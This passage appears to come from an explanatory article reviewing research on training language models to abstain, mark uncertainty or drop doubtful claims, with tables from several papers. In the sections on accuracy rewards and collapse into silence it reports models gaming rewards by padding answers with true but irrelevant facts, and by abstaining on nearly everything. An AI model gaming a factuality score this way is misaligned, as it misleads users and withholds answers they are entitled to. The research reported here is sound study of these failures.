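| Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always abstaining |
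|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

Any penalty for a wrong answer above 2/49, or about 0.04, puts the more cautious model ahead. With a penalty of 1, however, a program that always abstained would beat both. The comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told about a penalty and might have abstained more if they had been.

Telling models the threshold may not be enough. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) stated the thresholds to four small open models, each at three stages of training. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. The wording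 of the instruction, not the threshold, had changed their behaviour.

The models did little better when Moon's prompt stated the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged about 0.04.

Larger models do respond to the threshold. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as it rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored below a program that always abstains.

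### Marking, accuracy and silence in training

A developer can build such incentives into training instead of stating them in a prompt. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*LoGU*, 2024) trained models to express uncertainty about particular details within a long answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, 2025) rewarded accuracy and gave no credit for admitting doubt. Chen, Asai and colleagues (*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, 2025) rewarded any answer in which a checker found no error, including "I don't know".

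| Method and model | What it trains | Correct claims per answer | Other claims per answer | Expressions of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Marking | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 after training |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 | Not counted |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy and silence | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 | Not counted |

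"Other claims" are those that the check refuted or couldn't support. The first and last rows cover biographies and the middle row averages six sets of questions, so comparing the rows is a poor way to judge which method is best. Within each row, the training removed at least half of the "other claims".

### Saying what the model doesn't know

LoGU builds its training data from the model's own answers. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims and checks them against retrieved pages. To make a good version of the answer, it rewrites some of the wrong claims as admissions of doubt, so that a false date of birth becomes "I am not sure when [the person] was born". To make a bad version, it turns correct claims into admissions of doubt and leaves the wrong ones in place. The model is first trained to imitate the good versions. Preference training then teaches it to favour the good version over the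 original answer, and the original over the bad version.

The second stage is needed because a model can pick up the phrase "I am not sure" without learning when to use it. This stage also works best when the training examples are built from the model's own mistakes. Llama 3 made 5.9 wrong claims per biography instead of 4.8 when it was trained on examples built from Mistral's answers, presumably because the two models have different gaps in their knowledge.

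Most of Mistral's wrong claims were dropped without being marked as uncertain. Wrong claims fell by 21 per biography, while only about 6 expressions of uncertainty appeared. This happened because the researchers capped the share of uncertain statements in the training examples to keep the text readable. If an answer had 16 correct claims and 24 wrong ones and the cap was 20 per cent, GPT-4o would rewrite 4 of the wrong claims as uncertain and drop the other 20. LoGU therefore trains models to omit claims as well as mark them, and the biographies shrank from 401 to 256 tokens on average.

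Yang and colleagues checked whether the marks were in the right places by turning each doubtful detail into a short question and putting it to the model. A mark counted as accurate if it concerned a specific detail and the model got the question wrong. In biographies, 80.7 per cent of Mistral's marks were accurate, compared with only 54.6 per cent on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics.

Models that were only prompted to express doubt were vaguer than the trained models. The prompted models tended to write that they had no detailed information about someone's early life, which doesn't tell the reader which details to distrust. The trained models more often named a specific gap, such as a date of birth.

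People who rated the answers found them most helpful when about 20 per cent of the statements expressed uncertainty. At 60 per cent, both helpfulness and fluency dropped noticeably. This is some evidence against blanket hedging and suggests that readers value a few well-placed marks of uncertainty.

Even when accurate, a mark such as "I am not sure when she was born" leaves out the claim, so the reader has nothing to look up. "Born in 1974 (no source found)" gives a year to check against a register. Including the year is more useful unless readers ignore the label, in which case leaving it out is safer. Marks of the first kind also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than missing sources, so a correctly memorised date would go unmarked even if the answer gave the reader no way to check it.

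### True statements that miss the question

Rewarding accuracy alone is simpler. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore to count the supported claims (F) and all claims (T) in each answer. Their full reward is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term measures accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so the team rewrote it to run many steps at once, which cut the time to under five seconds.

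Consider the first term alone. If the model adds a claim with probability p of being supported, the average result is (F + p)/(T + 2). A little algebra shows that this is higher than before only if

p > F/(T + 1)

so the bar for adding a claim is the answer's current score. An answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 9/10, and a tenth claim is worth adding only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to pass. The better the answer already is, the more the reward favours claims that can hardly fail.

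The easiest claims to support are general statements that don't answer the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of the model wrote that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

The table shows the results for different weights. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

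| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail produced the highest share of supported claims but the least helpful answers, which the researchers found the model had padded with general facts. They chose the version rewarded for accuracy and relevance as their main model, so a model judge is needed to keep the trained model from gaming a score based partly on factual accuracy.

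They had also expected that rewarding accuracy alone would make answers less detailed, but in this experiment the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. One possible reason is the extra 1 in F/(T + 1), which gives an answer consisting of one supported claim a score of only 1/2.

The gains may be smaller than they look, because VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores. The team ran it with different models in training and testing, which reduces the problem, but no humans checked the results.

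### Rewarding "I don't know" as much as a right answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues chose a harsher rule. A model judge compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives a reward of 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Padding the answer with true statements no longer raises the reward, because it can't exceed 1.

Adding claims to an answer can only lower its chance of earning this reward. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing the check, an answer with 5 claims earns the reward 77 per cent of the time, and one with 20 claims earns it 36 per cent of the time. "I don't know" always earns it, so a model that maximised only this reward would never attempt an answer.

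A second term in the training objective discourages very short, uninformative answers by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The easiest way to raise the reward is then to keep the answers that were already right and change the rest. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the model wrote the short answers anyway, so the balance between informing and staying silent depends on a setting unrelated to factual accuracy.

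With a suitable setting, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per biography to 13.6 while losing almost none of the correct ones. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 per cent. When told to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before, so it had not lost the knowledge. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by less than one point, while that of a model trained on VeriScore fell by more than 12.

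But the judge looks only for contradictions, so it passes any claim that no document mentions. The VeriScore paper found that search results seldom contradict the claims they fail to support, so a checker of this kind would pass nearly all of those claims. The reward teaches a model to avoid claims that the web refutes, but gives it no reason to mark claims that nobody can check.

A developer could apply the same all-or-nothing idea to citations by giving a score of zero to any answer with a reference that doesn't exist. Fixed code could do most of that check. But the model could avoid the penalty by citing nothing, or by citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim, so this rule wouldn't teach it to mark unsupported claims either.

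### How training can collapse into silence

Even a reward with the right incentives may not produce the right behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for falling back on a safe option. In theory, a model should attempt a task whenever its chance of success is above c.

One test of this used a small neural network that had to find its way through a maze. It could head for the goal or take a clear passage to a nearby safe square. With standard training and c = 0.1, it almost stopped using the safe square. At c = 0.2, it kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 upwards, it quickly learned to go to the safe square every time and never solved a maze again, although every maze had a solution.

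The network gets stuck because it learns only from what it tries. Once it almost always chooses the safe square, it hardly ever succeeds at anything else, and the training signal that could pull it back shrinks towards zero. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm makes rare successes count for more. Raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as raising it from 40 to 80 per cent, so there is always a strong incentive not to give up.

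On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious model trained this way answered 8.9 per cent wrongly, down from 79.1 per cent. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points below that of a model trained without credit for declining to answer. It must have declined at least 73 per cent of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

These models abandon whole tasks and don't mark single claims, but a reward for marking claims could fail in the same way. Once a model marks every claim, it no longer gets feedback on which ones would have passed a check.

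### A confidence figure for every claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) comes closer to marking the claims a model cannot support. Its method, CURE, trains a model to draft its answer as a list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Software drops the claims whose confidence is below a threshold. The model then writes the answer from the remaining claims, and the text shows the confidence beside each one.

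In the last stage of training, a correct claim scores 0.4 and a wrong one scores −0.6, so a claim is worth making if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of being right. This is the earlier formula with L = 1.5 and r = 0, on a different scale. As expected from that formula, the model ends up omitting doubtful claims. A developer who wanted them marked could display the low-confidence claims with a label instead of deleting them.

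Liu and Wang first tried training accuracy and confidence with a single reward. As the model improved, most of its claims were correct, so high confidence was usually right. The model ended up giving about 95 per cent of its claims a confidence above 0.9, which made the scores nearly useless for telling correct claims from incorrect ones.

They then trained confidence and accuracy separately. To train confidence, they used pairs of drafts that made the same claims with different confidence figures, so the model could not improve its score by changing the claims. To train accuracy, they applied the reward only to the words of the claims, not to the confidence figures.

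On biographies, 65.9 per cent of CURE's claims were correct, compared with 47.1 per cent for a model by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues that started from the same version of Llama. CURE's confidence figures are less impressive. Given one correct and one incorrect claim from FactBench, a set of difficult questions, CURE gave the correct one the higher confidence about 67 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. On biographies it did so 68 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the 69 per cent that the untrained model achieved with the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Readers should therefore not rely heavily on a confidence figure such as "0.9" beside a claim.

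These language-model experiments all used small open models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models store more facts and may estimate more accurately which of their claims are correct, but each reward would still favour the same behaviour.

### Leaving the marks to outside software

A model that marks its own claims can omit a mark or put it in the wrong place. The World Bank's verifier avoids this by treating every number as unverified until it matches a record. However, its labels show only whether a claim has passed a check, not whether the model was guessing, so a famous date and an invented claim get the same label if neither has a source. The model may be able to distinguish them to some extent. An interface could show both the check's result and the model's uncertainty, as long as it kept "not checked" separate from "the model is unsure".

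Software can also decide whether to keep an answer, using the model's own estimate that it is correct. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct. Code read the probability the model gave to "correct", adjusted it using questions with known answers, and kept the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold can never let more answers through, a consistency the models did not maintain when they decided for themselves. At a threshold of 0.5, the method also clearly outscored the models' own decisions in the "I abstain" format. At 0.75 the advantage was uncertain, and at 0.9 it was small.

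Conformal methods go further and choose the threshold to meet an error target. Suppose a developer wants at least 90 per cent of biographies to contain no false claims. The procedure is:

1. Collect 99 biographies by the model, with a confidence score for every claim, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. For each biography, note the highest score that any false claim received, or 0 if it has none. Deleting every claim up to that score would remove all the errors.
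3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th from the bottom. Say it is 0.82.
4. In each new biography, delete every claim with a score of 0.82 or less.

This works because, if a new biography comes from the same mix as the other 99, its highest score, calculated the same way, is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest of those 99 scores, and if so, the deletion removes every false claim. For n biographies and a permitted failure rate α, the cutoff is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

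The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but if false claims often score as high as true ones, the threshold has to be so high that it also removes most of the true claims. An empty biography meets the target too, since it contains no errors. The target gets harder to meet as answers get longer. For a biography with 20 independent claims to be free of errors 90 per cent of the time, each claim must be right about 99.5 per cent of the time.

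Software could label the low-scoring claims instead of deleting them, and the guarantee would then cover the unlabelled text. This avoids the dilemma over r if training gives no reward for labelled claims, because the model then has no incentive to add more of them.

The 90 per cent is an average over all biographies. The method could reach it by succeeding for nearly every celebrity while failing for a third of obscure people, if the obscure people were rare enough. The figure also applies only to text like the labelled sample. Moon's results show that a threshold can stop working when the questions change. An outside threshold calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, did worse on PopQA at 0.75 than the models' own decisions in the "I abstain" format. A developer who moved from biographies to medical answers would need people to label a new set of claims before relying on the threshold.
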